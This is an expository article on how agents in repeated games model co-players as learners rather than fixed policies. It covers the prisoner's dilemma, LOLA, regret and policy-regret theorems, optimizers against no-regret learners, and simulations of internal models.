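# Modeling co-players as learners rather than fixed policies

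## How learning is mistaken for betrayal

Co-player modeling is a topic in game theory and machine learning about how an agent that meets another agent repeatedly forms expectations about what the other will do. In this literature, an agent is anything that picks actions and receives payoffs, such as a person, a firm or a bidding program. A co-player is the other agent in the game, whether partner or rival. People, firms and programs adjust to their experience, which includes the conduct of the agent trying to predict them. The simplest expectation, that a co-player will keep following the same rule, is therefore often wrong.

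Suppose a partner who used to cooperate nine times in ten now cooperates seven times in ten. The partner may have turned hostile, or it may have the same aims as before and have learned that cooperating slightly less earns a slightly higher reward. Below, "misreading" means mistaking learning under unchanged aims for a change of aims, or mistaking a change of aims for learning.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

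Much of the research uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect in each round. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the LOLA method, uses the following payoffs. They are all losses or zero, so a number closer to zero is better.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
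|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1 each | agent −3, co-player 0 |
| Agent defects | agent 0, co-player −3 | −2 each |

Whatever the co-player does, an agent scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, and it scores two points more when the co-player cooperates. In a single round, mutual defection is therefore the only pair of choices from which neither agent can gain by changing its own choice alone, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Repeating the game opens other possibilities, because an agent can base its next move on the previous round.

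A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its action from what it has observed. A memory-one policy depends only on the previous round. Since a round can end in four ways, five probabilities of cooperating fully describe such a policy, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and then copies the co-player's last move, cooperates with probability 1 at the opening and after the co-player cooperates, and with probability 0 after the co-player defects. Generous tit-for-tat is the same except that it sometimes cooperates after the co-player defects.

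To compare policies, we need to summarize a long run of payoffs as one number. The usual choice is the discounted value, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the payoff in round t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Later rounds count more when γ is closer to 1; Foerster and colleagues set it at 0.96 for this game. A simpler alternative is the mean payoff per round over a very long run.

Learning comes in when an agent changes the probabilities themselves. Let θ stand for the agent's list of probabilities, or for the network weights that produce them, and V for its value. The gradient of V lists how fast V changes as each entry of θ rises slightly. A gradient step moves θ a short way in the direction that raises V fastest:

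θ (new) = θ (old) + δ × gradient of V

The factor δ is the step size. A naive learner takes such steps to improve its own payoff while treating the other agents as fixed rather than as learners. When Foerster and colleagues paired naive learners with exact gradients and ran the game fifty times, the pairs ended with an average payoff of −1.98 per round, which is nearly full mutual defection. Each learner's objective contained only its own payoff, so neither was aiming to harm the other.

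### Fixed-policy models and learner models

A fixed-policy model assumes that a co-player's policy does not change. It treats all past moves as evidence about the same policy, so a longer record gives a better estimate. A learner model represents how the co-player's policy changes with experience, so it treats old moves as evidence about the co-player's initial policy and recent moves as evidence about its current one.

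Researchers have long known that the assumption of fixed co-players fails when several agents learn at once. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a moving target problem, because each agent is looking for the best reply to behavior that keeps changing. The survey sorts existing algorithms into five groups of increasing sophistication: those that ignore the change, those that forget old information, those that prepare replies to a given set of target opponents, those that learn models of their opponents, and those that also treat their opponents as strategic reasoners. Forgetting takes little computation and often works, but it only lets an estimate keep up with a drop from 0.9 to 0.7. It does not explain why the drop happened, and mistaking learning for betrayal is an error about the cause.

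Another survey of the same year, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), found that many methods still assumed unchanging behavior, and it listed tracking changing behavior as a significant open problem. Davies, Tian and Wang (2020) similarly wrote in *Learning to Model Opponent Learning* that most earlier work assumed either one stationary policy or switches within a set of stationary policies. If an agent assumes switches, and its set holds one friendly policy and one hostile policy, it can only register a co-player's gradual change as a jump from friend to enemy.

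An agent that uses a learner model has to commit itself on four points.

- **The objective.** What is the co-player trying to increase: its own payoff, the joint payoff, its lead over the agent? How much do later rounds count?
- **The update rule.** A gradient step is one possibility. Copying whoever did best is another, and so is reasoning afresh from the record of play.
- **The step size.** How far does the co-player move each time?
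- **What the co-player observes.** It may see the agent's policy in full, only its moves, or only its own payoffs.

LOLA in its basic form specifies all four. It assumes that the co-player increases its own discounted value by one naive gradient step of a given size, and that the parameters of both sides are visible. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, object that explicit learner models need rigid assumptions about the learning rule. The objection has force, since even the step size, the least conspicuous of the four, can decide the outcome. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 gradient learners, each playing against the whole population. When all of them had a step size of 0.2, the population ended in unconditional defection. When they had the same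 objective but step sizes that varied between 0.01 and 0.39, around the same average, the population ended in generous tit-for-tat with nearly the best collective payoff, because the slow learners were still reciprocating cooperation when the population's course was settled.

### A partner who learns to defect

The following example is invented. No experiment lies behind it, only arithmetic with the payoffs above, averaged over a long run.

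Agent B cooperates with probability y, whatever has happened before. Agent A plays generous tit-for-tat: it always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives a defection with probability f. A therefore cooperates in a share x = y + f(1 − y) of the rounds. B's average payoff is −2, plus 2 for each time A cooperates, minus 1 for each time B does, which makes −2 + 2x − y. With x written out, this becomes

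B's payoff = −2 + 2f + [2(1 − f) − 1] × y

The bracket is the rate at which B's payoff changes as B cooperates more. One extra act of cooperation lowers B's payoff by 1 point. It also raises A's chance of cooperating on the next move by 1 − f, since A would have forgiven a defection with probability f anyway. A's cooperation is worth 2 points to B, so B breaks even at f = 0.5. Wolfe and Plotkin derived the general rule: cooperating more raises a player's payoff when the co-player's degree of reciprocity, the gap between its chance of cooperating after a cooperation and after a defection, exceeds the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit. Here that ratio is 1/2 and A's degree of reciprocity is 1 − f. Their varied population settled on a generous tit-for-tat whose forgiveness was just below the same threshold.

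Suppose A is somewhat too lenient, with f = 0.6. The rate is 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, so if B learns by gradient steps, it will defect more. With a step size of 0.1, y drops by 0.02 per step, from 0.9 to 0.7 in ten steps. B's payoff barely improves, from −0.98 to −0.94, but A's falls from −1.16 to −1.48, so to A it looks as if a good partner has begun to take advantage.

Suppose first that A holds a fixed-policy model and permanently defects against anyone it judges hostile. B's new behavior does not fit the friendly policy A had attributed to it, so A concludes that B was always hostile or has become so, and defects from then on. A's moves no longer depend on B's, so B loses one point each time it cooperates. The rate becomes −1. B's cooperation falls five times as fast as before and reaches zero in seven steps. A sees B defect more and more, as an enemy would, and this evidence seems to confirm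 A's judgment, although A's own response produced it.

Now give A a learner model. A works out how B's payoff depends on B's cooperation under A's present policy, finds the rate of −0.2, and sees the slide as an effect of its own leniency. It cuts f to 0.2. The rate becomes 2 × 0.8 − 1 = +0.6, and B is back at full cooperation in five steps. A has chosen its behavior for its effect on what B will learn, which the literature calls opponent shaping. (A less scrupulous A could use the same knowledge for extortion, rewarding B's cooperation just enough to keep it coming while taking the larger share.)

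| Moment | y | A's payoff | B's payoff | Rate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, f = 0.6 | 0.9 | −1.16 | −0.98 | −0.2 |
| After the slide, f = 0.6 | 0.7 | −1.48 | −0.94 | −0.2 |
| A turns to constant defection | 0.7 | −0.60 | −2.70 | −1 |
| Where that ends | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| A instead cuts f to 0.2 | 0.7 | −1.36 | −1.18 | +0.6 |
| Where that ends | 1 | −1 | −1 | +0.6 |

At first, A does better if it mistakes B's learning for betrayal. Switching to constant defection immediately gives A −0.60, compared with −1.36 for the milder correction. The milder correction comes out ahead only after B's third learning step, and its advantage eventually reaches one point per round.

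All of this depends on B learning the way A supposes. A spiteful B would instead try to increase its lead over A. That lead equals 3f(1 − y), so it changes with y at the rate −3f, or −1.8 when f = 0.6. With a step size one ninth of the harmless B's, the spiteful B produces the same slide from 0.9 to 0.7. A can't yet tell the two apart from the record, and if B is spiteful, an A that attributes the slide to its own leniency makes the opposite mistake. A can tell them apart by lowering f to 0.2, because y then rises for the harmless B and keeps falling for the spiteful one. If A always defects instead, y falls for both, and A never finds out which B it faced.

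A subtler error is to misjudge B's patience while correctly identifying its aim. A replies to each move a round later, so a B with discount factor γ has a rate of 2γ(1 − f) − 1. If γ is one half or less, no level of forgiveness makes that rate positive, and A's correction fails even though B has no ill will toward A.

### Payoffs and attributions

The example raises two separate questions. Do agents that model their co-players as learners mistake adaptation for betrayal less often than agents that model them as fixed policies? And does an agent that assumes the wrong learning rule misread its co-players in new ways instead?

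Neither question is about payoffs as such. An attribution is what one agent concludes about another, such as that B has turned hostile, and conduct doesn't reliably reveal it. A defected constantly because it judged B hostile, but an A that only calculated payoffs and had no opinion of B's character would have defected too, and from the first round, because defecting against a co-player that cooperates with a fixed probability always saves a point and never affects the co-player's later moves. An observer who recorded only moves and payoffs would find the two agents identical. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, note that choices and payoffs remain the main measures in studies of language models (programs trained on text) that play repeated games.

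Where researchers have measured a model's beliefs separately from its results, they have found that it can choose well while misidentifying its opponent. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play 250 thirty-round prisoner's dilemmas against five simple strategies. They interrupted its written reasoning after every sentence and measured the probabilities it gave to each possible opponent strategy and to each action. Against an opponent that moved at random, the model named the right strategy only 26 percent of the time, yet it put a probability of 0.87 on the best action. That action was defection, which the model favored whenever it was unsure.

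The same leaning hurt the model against tit-for-tat. Over the thirty rounds, the average probability it assigned to the correct identity fell from 0.56 to 0.43, and its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for an opponent that always defects. This is close to A's predicament, since the model's own defections produced the hostile record. But it is not quite a case of learning mistaken for betrayal, because the opponents never learned and the prompt described the model's opponent as fixed. The model also saw only the last ten rounds, and ten rounds of mutual defection look the same from either strategy. Some of its errors were therefore not errors of inference, as Tirapongprasert and colleagues acknowledge, although the model could have distinguished the two strategies by cooperating once.

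A player can also hold sound beliefs and still play poorly, so bad results don't prove that it misread the game. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple statistical models to recover beliefs about hidden features of a game, such as an opponent's strategy or cards, from the internal activity of three language models. Acting optimally on these beliefs would have improved the language models' payoffs in about 95 percent of games.

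Xie and colleagues come closest to studying a co-player that learns. In their repeated game of hide-and-seek, some opponents updated their beliefs by known rules, so the experimenters could compare a language model's forecasts with the opponent's true probabilities. After they trained a small model on examples of good play, its payoffs improved in both roles against an opponent that itself models another agent's learning. On six recorded matches, however, its forecasts were less accurate than a constant guess of one half, with a mean squared error of 0.131 compared with 0.052. The forecasts covered only the opponent's next move and its beliefs, so they do not show whether the model would have interpreted a change in the opponent's play as a change in its aims.

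## Theorems on playing against a learner

In the invented example, A stopped B's slide because it knew B's learning rule exactly. Game theorists have asked how well a player can do with far less knowledge, sometimes with only a guarantee that the co-player learns competently. They call the player who plans ahead the optimizer and the other the learner. Their theorems are about payoffs and don't cover what either player concludes about the other's aims, so they bear on misreading only indirectly, mostly through what they imply about prediction.

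### Regret, and the value of committing first

Suppose a game lasts T rounds, in which the optimizer plays a₁, …, a_T and the learner plays b₁, …, b_T. Let u be the learner's payoff. The learner's regret is the gap between what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the optimizer and what the learner did earn:

regret = max over b of Σ u(aₜ, b) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

An algorithm is no-regret if its expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, whatever the optimizer does. For example, a regret of √T is 1,000 points over a million rounds, or a thousandth of a point per round.

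Swap regret is a stricter measure. It groups the rounds by the action the learner took and allows a different replacement action for each group, such as Middle in every round where the learner played Right. A no-swap-regret algorithm also keeps this larger gap below any fixed share of T.

A mean-based algorithm tracks the total each action would have earned so far and almost never plays an action that is clearly behind. Precisely, there is a small number g, shrinking toward zero as the number of rounds T grows, such that the algorithm gives probability at most g to any action whose total trails another's by more than gT. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights (also called Hedge), which makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its total.

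The Stackelberg value, V, is the most the optimizer can get on average in a single round where it goes first. The optimizer announces a mix of actions and must stick to it, and the learner then picks its best reply, breaking ties in the optimizer's favor. V is never lower than the optimizer's payoff in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

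### What an optimizer can gain

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that an optimizer can earn almost V per round against any no-regret learner, without knowing which algorithm the learner runs. The optimizer plays nearly the mix it would have announced, shifted slightly to make the reply it wants the learner's only best reply. Any other action then lowers the learner's expected payoff by at least a fixed amount, so a learner whose regret grows more slowly than T can play other actions in only a vanishing share of rounds. The proof assumes that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that no mix of its other actions does at least as well against everything the optimizer might play.

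The optimizer can sometimes do better than V against a mean-based learner, and Deng and colleagues give a game that shows how. The optimizer chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first. Their version contains a small payoff that depends on g and equals 0.01 when g = 0.0001.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the optimizer commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, which gives the optimizer −2 points. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, no column gives it more than 0 on average.

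The game now runs for a million rounds. The optimizer plays Top for the first half and Bottom for the second. An action is clearly behind when its total trails by more than 100. The learner's totals change as follows.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner then plays | Optimizer then earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | −10,000 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 500,000 | 5,000 | −500,000 | 0 | Left | 0 |
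| 505,100 | −100 | −494,900 | 0 | Right | 2 |
| 999,900 | −494,900 | −100 | 0 | any close action | uncertain |

For almost 495,000 rounds, the learner plays Right and the optimizer plays Bottom, which earns the optimizer 2 points per round. Even if every doubtful round goes as badly as possible, the optimizer averages at least 0.96 points per round, although commitment is worth nothing in this game.

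The learner earns roughly zero and has almost no regret, since Middle and Right both end with a total of zero and Left ends far below. Its mistake is to give a move from round 1 the same weight as a move from round 900,000, as a fixed-policy model would. The optimizer's behavior changes sharply halfway through because it planned the switch from the start, not because it learned anything or changed its aims. An agent that attributes changes in behavior only to learning or new aims cannot account for this third cause.

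The learner's mistake counts as swap regret, because Middle would have earned it one more point on every round when it played Right. Deng and colleagues proved that against a no-swap-regret learner the optimizer can't earn more than V per round in the long run. On the rounds when such a learner plays some action b, the optimizer's moves average out to some mix, and b must be very nearly a best reply to that mix, because otherwise the learner would have swap regret. V is by definition the most the optimizer can earn when the learner best-replies to a mix. The same cap holds for every no-regret learner in games where the players' payoffs always add up to a constant or the learner has only two actions.

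These results concern a single learner. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows by counterexample that the guarantee of V fails with two learners. In the game, two learners each earn 1 when they coordinate, either on Top and Left or on Bottom and Right. A third player, the optimizer, has a single action and earns 1 only when the learners play Bottom and Right. Its Stackelberg value is 1, assuming the learners settle on the equilibrium it prefers. But the learners may start at Top and Left, where neither incurs any regret, so they stay there and the optimizer earns 0 in every round.

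The guarantee fails even if the optimizer assumes the worst equilibrium. With slightly different payoffs, that pessimistic value is 0, but D'Andrea's learners cycle through three outcomes and the optimizer gets −1/3 per round. If the learners satisfy a condition close to no-swap-regret, the optimizer can secure a lower benchmark, in which the learners may correlate their actions. An optimizer that models each learner separately would miss the cycling in this example, because the learners are mainly learning from each other.

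### Why a no-regret learner defects

The theorem guaranteeing V doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, because defection dominates cooperation there, but a direct argument bounds the optimizer's payoff. Each time the learner cooperates, it adds one point to its regret against "always defect". A no-regret learner can therefore cooperate only in a vanishing share of rounds, so the optimizer can't average more than −2 in the long run.

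The Stackelberg value is also −2. The learner's best reply is to defect whatever mix the optimizer announces, and the optimizer's best reply to a defector is also to defect. Committing first does not help because the optimizer commits only to a mix for one round, so it cannot reward anything the learner does.

A no-regret learner doesn't respond when tit-for-tat rewards cooperation, because its regret compares its payoff with what another action would have earned against the same moves. This assumes the co-player would have made those moves whatever the learner did. The assumption is stricter than a fixed-policy model, since a fixed policy such as tit-for-tat still reacts to the learner. A could bring B back to cooperation by forgiving less only because B took A's reactions into account when calculating its payoff.

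Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argued in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning once the environment reacts to the algorithm's actions. In their example, an algorithm finds an action that always causes the environment to make every action equally bad on the next round. If the algorithm repeats that action forever, its regret stays tiny even though it performs badly, because every alternative looks just as bad.

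Their remedy is policy regret. It compares the learner's payoff with what a constant action would have earned if the learner had played it from the beginning and the co-player had reacted to it. The difference is easy to compute for 100 rounds against tit-for-tat:

| Learner's conduct | Payoff | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| Always defects | −198 | 0 | 98 |

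Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that ordinary regret and policy regret can conflict completely, so that doing well by one measure means doing badly by the other. In their construction, the learner earns 1/2 for playing the same action as in the previous two rounds, 1 for switching after two rounds of the same action, and 0 if its last two actions differed. The learner does best by never switching, but it then has an ordinary regret of 1/2 per round. Every strategy with low ordinary regret earns almost nothing.

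Arora, Dekel and Tewari also showed how to convert an ordinary learning algorithm into one with low policy regret, if the co-player's reaction depends only on the learner's last few moves. The converted algorithm holds each action for a block of rounds longer than the co-player's memory and learns only from the block's average. Against tit-for-tat with blocks of 100, a switch to cooperation earns −3 once and −1 thereafter, an average of −1.02. A switch to defection earns 0 once and −2 thereafter, an average of −1.98, so the algorithm now correctly rates cooperation higher. The converted algorithm learns more slowly. Its policy regret grows as T to the power 2/3, where T is the number of rounds, while ordinary regret grows as the square root of T. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

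Against a co-player with unlimited memory, no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret. The proof uses a co-player that punishes the learner in every later round if the learner's first move was the wrong one. Every algorithm has some first action that it plays with positive probability, and the co-player can treat that action as the wrong one. An agent that permanently defects against anyone it has once judged hostile is a co-player of this kind, because the other side cannot end the defection, however well it learns.

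Avoiding policy regret doesn't by itself produce cooperation either. The 2018 paper proved that if both players use stable no-regret algorithms, meaning that changing a few recent observations hardly changes their output, then neither has policy regret. Two players using multiplicative weights, which is one such algorithm, both end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Neither has policy regret, because a few more cooperative moves by one would hardly have changed what the other did. Tit-for-tat made cooperation worthwhile only because it responds immediately, and it is not a no-regret algorithm.

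As *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) points out, a weakness of this early work is that it compares a learner only with constant actions. The sensible policies in a repeated dilemma are mostly conditional. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extended policy regret to Markov games, in which actions also change a shared state. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) compares the learner with a whole class of policies that depend on the history. It represents the co-player by a fixed function from the learner's last few policies to the co-player's next one. This is a very general model of a learner, since it allows almost any reaction as long as the co-player forgets the distant past and the way it reacts never changes.

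### Unknown rules, unknown payoffs and hard computations

An optimizer that wants to exceed V needs to know something about the learner's rule. Guo and Mu (2023), in *The Optimal Strategy Against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*, assume it knows the rule completely. For games in which each player has two actions and the players' interests are opposed, they show that the optimal sequence of moves against Hedge repeats in a cycle, except for a short stretch at the end. They concede that knowing the rule seems unrealistic, and suggest that a player who doesn't know it could try to identify it first.

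*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) relaxes that assumption. The learner responds only to how often the optimizer played each action in the last m rounds. The optimizer knows m and has a list of rules the learner might be using, but doesn't know which one it uses. For each rule, the optimizer works out a sequence of 2m moves, the first m to fill the learner's memory and the last m to exploit the learner's responses. It then treats the sequences as slot machines with unknown payouts and uses a standard method to find the best one.

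This earns at least half of what an optimizer who knew the rule could earn, minus a term that grows as the square root of (number of rules × m × T). With ten rules, a memory of five and a million rounds, that term is about 7,000 points, again ignoring constants. The strategy loses more from the halving, which happens because it spends every other block on preparation. The theorem also requires payoffs between 0 and 1 and a "blank" action, which few real relationships offer, that gives both players nothing and clears the learner's memory after m repetitions.

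Ahmadi and colleagues define the bonus from deception as the gain over the best fixed and publicly announced mix of actions. They measured it in games with random payoffs, against a learner that always plays whatever would have done best so far. The average bonus was substantial when the players' interests were opposed and consistently low when payoffs were drawn independently. The bonus is zero when one of the learner's actions beats the rest whatever the other player does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Manipulating a learner's expectations may therefore bring little when the players share some interests.

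*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) studies which algorithm a learner should commit to when it doesn't know its opponent's payoffs, only the probabilities of several possible sets of payoffs. The opponent doesn't have to guess the learning rule, because it sees the learner's algorithm in advance and plans the whole game perfectly against it.

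The solution represents each algorithm by a menu, the set of long-run outcomes that an opponent can bring about by playing against it. An opponent with given payoffs picks its favorite outcome, so the learner can design a menu that works well on average across the possible opponents. If the algorithm must be no-regret, a computer can find the best one efficiently. Without that restriction, the method is efficient only when the game or the number of possible opponents is small. The learner is uncertain about its opponent's aims, but it doesn't need to identify the opponent because each one chooses its own outcome from the menu.

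In the third case, the optimizer knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. A mean-based learner's next move depends almost entirely on its running totals, so those totals are a complete model of the learner, and the optimizer only has to plan with it. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that this planning can be intractable. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can guarantee, in every game, a payoff within a certain fixed amount per round of what the best sequence of moves earns.

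The proof encodes a hard problem in the game, that of finding a large set of points in a network with no two connected. To earn anything at a point, the optimizer must first build up the learner's total for one action and then collect the reward. Building up two connected points raises the total for an "alarm" action, which draws the learner away from the rewarding one. Finding the best plan therefore requires solving the network problem.

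This result has two limits. First, when interests are directly opposed, the optimizer doesn't need to plan, because playing the best reply to the learner's current mix comes within the learner's regret of the optimum. Second, the hard games get larger as the number of rounds, T, increases. When the optimizer has only two actions, the exact method of Ahmadi and colleagues runs in time that grows with the square of T, which is feasible. The theorem therefore doesn't make steering hard in a prisoner's dilemma, though it does show that a correct learner model may be useless in practice in large games.

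### Two players who predict each other

So far one player learns and the other plans. A new difficulty appears when each player tries to predict the other and acts on its prediction. It is easiest to see in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a point if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins it if they differ. If each player could foresee the other's next move and played the best reply to it, the coins would have to both agree and differ, which is impossible.

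John Nachbar turned this into a general theorem in 1997, in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*. His players start with beliefs about each other's policy for the whole game, update them by the rules of probability and choose the policy that is best given those beliefs. Nachbar proved that for many repeated games, three desirable conditions can't all hold: each player learns to predict any co-player it considers possible; the policies it considers possible are varied, with no built-in preference for one kind; and the co-player's actual policy is among them. If the beliefs are varied enough, each player chooses a policy that the other was certain it would not choose.

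In matching pennies, for example, every deterministic policy for the matcher has a twin policy for the mismatcher that predicts the matcher's move and plays the opposite. Suppose the matcher's beliefs are varied enough to include this twin, and the matcher would learn to predict it. The matcher could then win by matching the twin's moves, whereas its original policy would keep losing. Under these conditions, the original policy can't be the matcher's best choice.

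Dean Foster and Peyton Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) studies a game like matching pennies in which chance slightly alters the payoffs at the start and neither player knows the other's payoffs. Both players are perfectly rational and see only each other's moves. Foster and Young proved that, whatever learning rules the players use, their predictions are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time. Good prediction would require both to mix heads and tails about equally. But a perfectly rational player mixes only if it is exactly indifferent between the two, and even a tiny change in its forecast makes it choose only heads or only tails. The other player sees this and adjusts, which disrupts the forecast again.

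The replies each give up one of the assumptions. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had already proved in 1993 that rational players learn to predict each other, and come to play close to a Nash equilibrium, if their initial beliefs give some weight to what the others will actually do. Nachbar's theorem is consistent with this, but it shows that such beliefs must be special and doesn't explain how players would acquire them. In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein constructed a large class of policies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that same class, but the class includes policies that no ordinary computer program can run exactly. Foster and Young themselves weakened rationality in 2003. Their players optimize only approximately, test a hypothesis about the co-player against its recent moves, and adopt a new one at random when the test fails. Such players are close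 to equilibrium most of the time.

The impossibility results therefore don't rule out learner models in general, and a game of pure conflict is the least favorable setting for such models. But the results do count against detecting betrayal by inferring a change of aims whenever a well-founded forecast fails. In Foster and Young's setting, forecasts keep failing even though the payoffs never change after the start, so an agent that read each failure as a change of aims would be wrong every time.

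### Verdicts about aims

An agent can have a payoff guarantee without knowing what its co-player wants. Suppose the harmless B and the spiteful B were both no-regret learners. Whatever the optimizer does, defecting raises the harmless B's payoff by 1 point and the spiteful B's lead by 3. Both learners therefore end up defecting, the optimizer's best average is −2 against either, and the theorems above apply to both in the same way. Economists can use the regret inequality to infer from a learner's moves which payoffs it could have, but in this game the two learners' moves may hardly differ.

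The method of Ahmadi and colleagues can also fail to distinguish a selfish version of a rule from a spiteful one, even if the two would respond differently to other sequences. An optimizer with both versions on its list searches for the sequence with the highest payoff. If both versions respond to that sequence in the same way, the optimizer stops without finding out which one it faced, and by the theorem's standard it has lost nothing.

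Theorems of this kind can establish that an agent can earn a given payoff without judging its co-player's aims correctly, or that in some games no amount of evidence will make its forecasts reliable. They cannot show how often agents misread one another, because they cover the worst case and leave out how common each kind of co-player is. A theorem about misreading would have to specify how the agent infers aims from a record of play, and count the wrong inferences. It would also have to let the agent choose moves for what they reveal, as A did when it cut its forgiveness, even when those moves lower its overall payoff.

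## Simulations in which the co-player's learning rule is assumed

In a simulation, researchers can inspect each player's model of the other instead of inferring it from moves and payoffs. Taiji and Ikegami (1998) did this for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players*, with two kinds of player, called Bob and Alice. Bob models its co-player as a fixed policy, while Alice assumes that its co-player is a Bob and so models it as a learner.

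### Bob and Alice

Bob predicts its co-player's next move from its own last move, using a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one round to the next. After every round, Bob retrains the network on the whole record of play. Each step back in time multiplies a round's weight by a forgetting factor of 0.9, so a move made ten rounds earlier counts about 35 percent as much as the latest one. Even so, at any given moment the network represents a player with a fixed way of responding, and Bob plans as if that will not change.

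To plan, Bob uses the network to forecast the replies to all 1,024 possible sequences of its own next ten moves, and picks the sequence with the highest total score. Alice instead trains a network on its own moves to reproduce the picture of Alice that a Bob would have formed by now. It then works out how a Bob with that picture would respond to each of the sixteen possible sequences of Alice's next four moves. (Taiji and Ikegami stopped at four moves to save computing time.) Alice may therefore cooperate now because cooperation will improve Bob's picture of it. Taiji and Ikegami describe this as educating Bob, and it was opponent shaping almost twenty years before LOLA.

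Bob did well against players whose policies really were fixed. After ten scripted rounds against tit-for-tat, it learned the policy perfectly and cooperated for at least 100 rounds. It also learned tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, and found the best reply, which is to alternate between defecting and cooperating.

Two Bobs fared much worse when paired with each other. Each started with twenty scripted rounds that taught it to model the other as a tit-for-tat player, and the best reply under that model is to cooperate. Both tried to cooperate at first, but defections became more frequent, and after 210 rounds both had settled into permanent defection. Retraining was part of the cause, since it shifted the networks slightly even when the latest moves matched their predictions, and the models drifted away from tit-for-tat. A long stretch of mutual cooperation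 also provides no evidence of how the co-player would respond to a defection. It fits a model of an unconditional cooperator just as well, and the best reply to such a player is to defect.

By the end, each Bob's network correctly predicted that the other Bob would always defect. But each Bob had aimed for a high score for itself throughout, and each had helped cause the defection that its network predicted. Anyone who concluded from the final network that the other Bob was hostile would be making A's mistake from the invented example.

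Two Alices also ended in permanent defection, even though each modeled the other as a learner. Each began with the belief that the other saw it as a tit-for-tat player. Each reasoned that a Bob with this belief would keep cooperating despite an occasional defection, so each defected occasionally. But each was facing another Alice, a different kind of learner, and cooperation soon broke down. Now and then one of them cooperated to educate the other, but this had no lasting effect.

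When Alice played a real Bob, its assumption about the learning rule was correct. For about 50 rounds, Alice defected as often as it could without losing Bob's cooperation. Then that pairing collapsed as well. Taiji and Ikegami measured the distance between Bob's actual network and Alice's reconstruction of it, and found that it was small while the cooperation lasted and grew when it broke down. Many different networks fit the same record of moves, and Alice had settled on a different one from Bob's, so its forecasts failed even though it had the right learning rule.

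This study is one of the few in the field to examine what one player expects of another, but its evidence is thin. Taiji and Ikegami show only single example runs, so readers can't tell how often cooperation would survive. The length of the decline also depended on the size of the network. With two memory units instead of four, the Bobs reached permanent defection after 90 rounds. The comparison between fixed and learning co-players is also slightly confounded, because Bob had a longer memory in the tit-for-tat run, with a forgetting factor of 0.95.

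### From predicting a learner to influencing it

Alice forecasts how its co-player will change and also chooses moves that influence the change. Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, studied forecasting without influence. Their two players each have two actions and adjust the probability of choosing the first one by gradient steps. Each player calculates its gradient against the co-player's forecast policy rather than its current one. In matching pennies, suppose the matcher shows heads with probability 0.7 and the mismatcher with probability 0.6. Against 0.6, the matcher gains by showing heads more often. But the mismatcher is about to show heads less often. If the matcher forecasts with a step size of 0.2, it predicts a probability of 0.44, against which it gains by showing heads less often. In this game, the policies of ordinary gradient learners cycle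 instead of settling. Zhang and Lesser proved that when one player forecasts and the other either forecasts or takes ordinary gradient steps, both policies settle at a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game with two actions each, provided the forecast does not look too far ahead. With too long a forecast, players can move in the wrong direction and settle at a point that is not an equilibrium.

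In the prisoner's dilemma, if each player chooses only a fixed probability of cooperating, defection yields a higher reward whatever the co-player is forecast to do, so players who only forecast still learn to defect. To do better, an agent has to account for how its own policy affects what its co-player learns.

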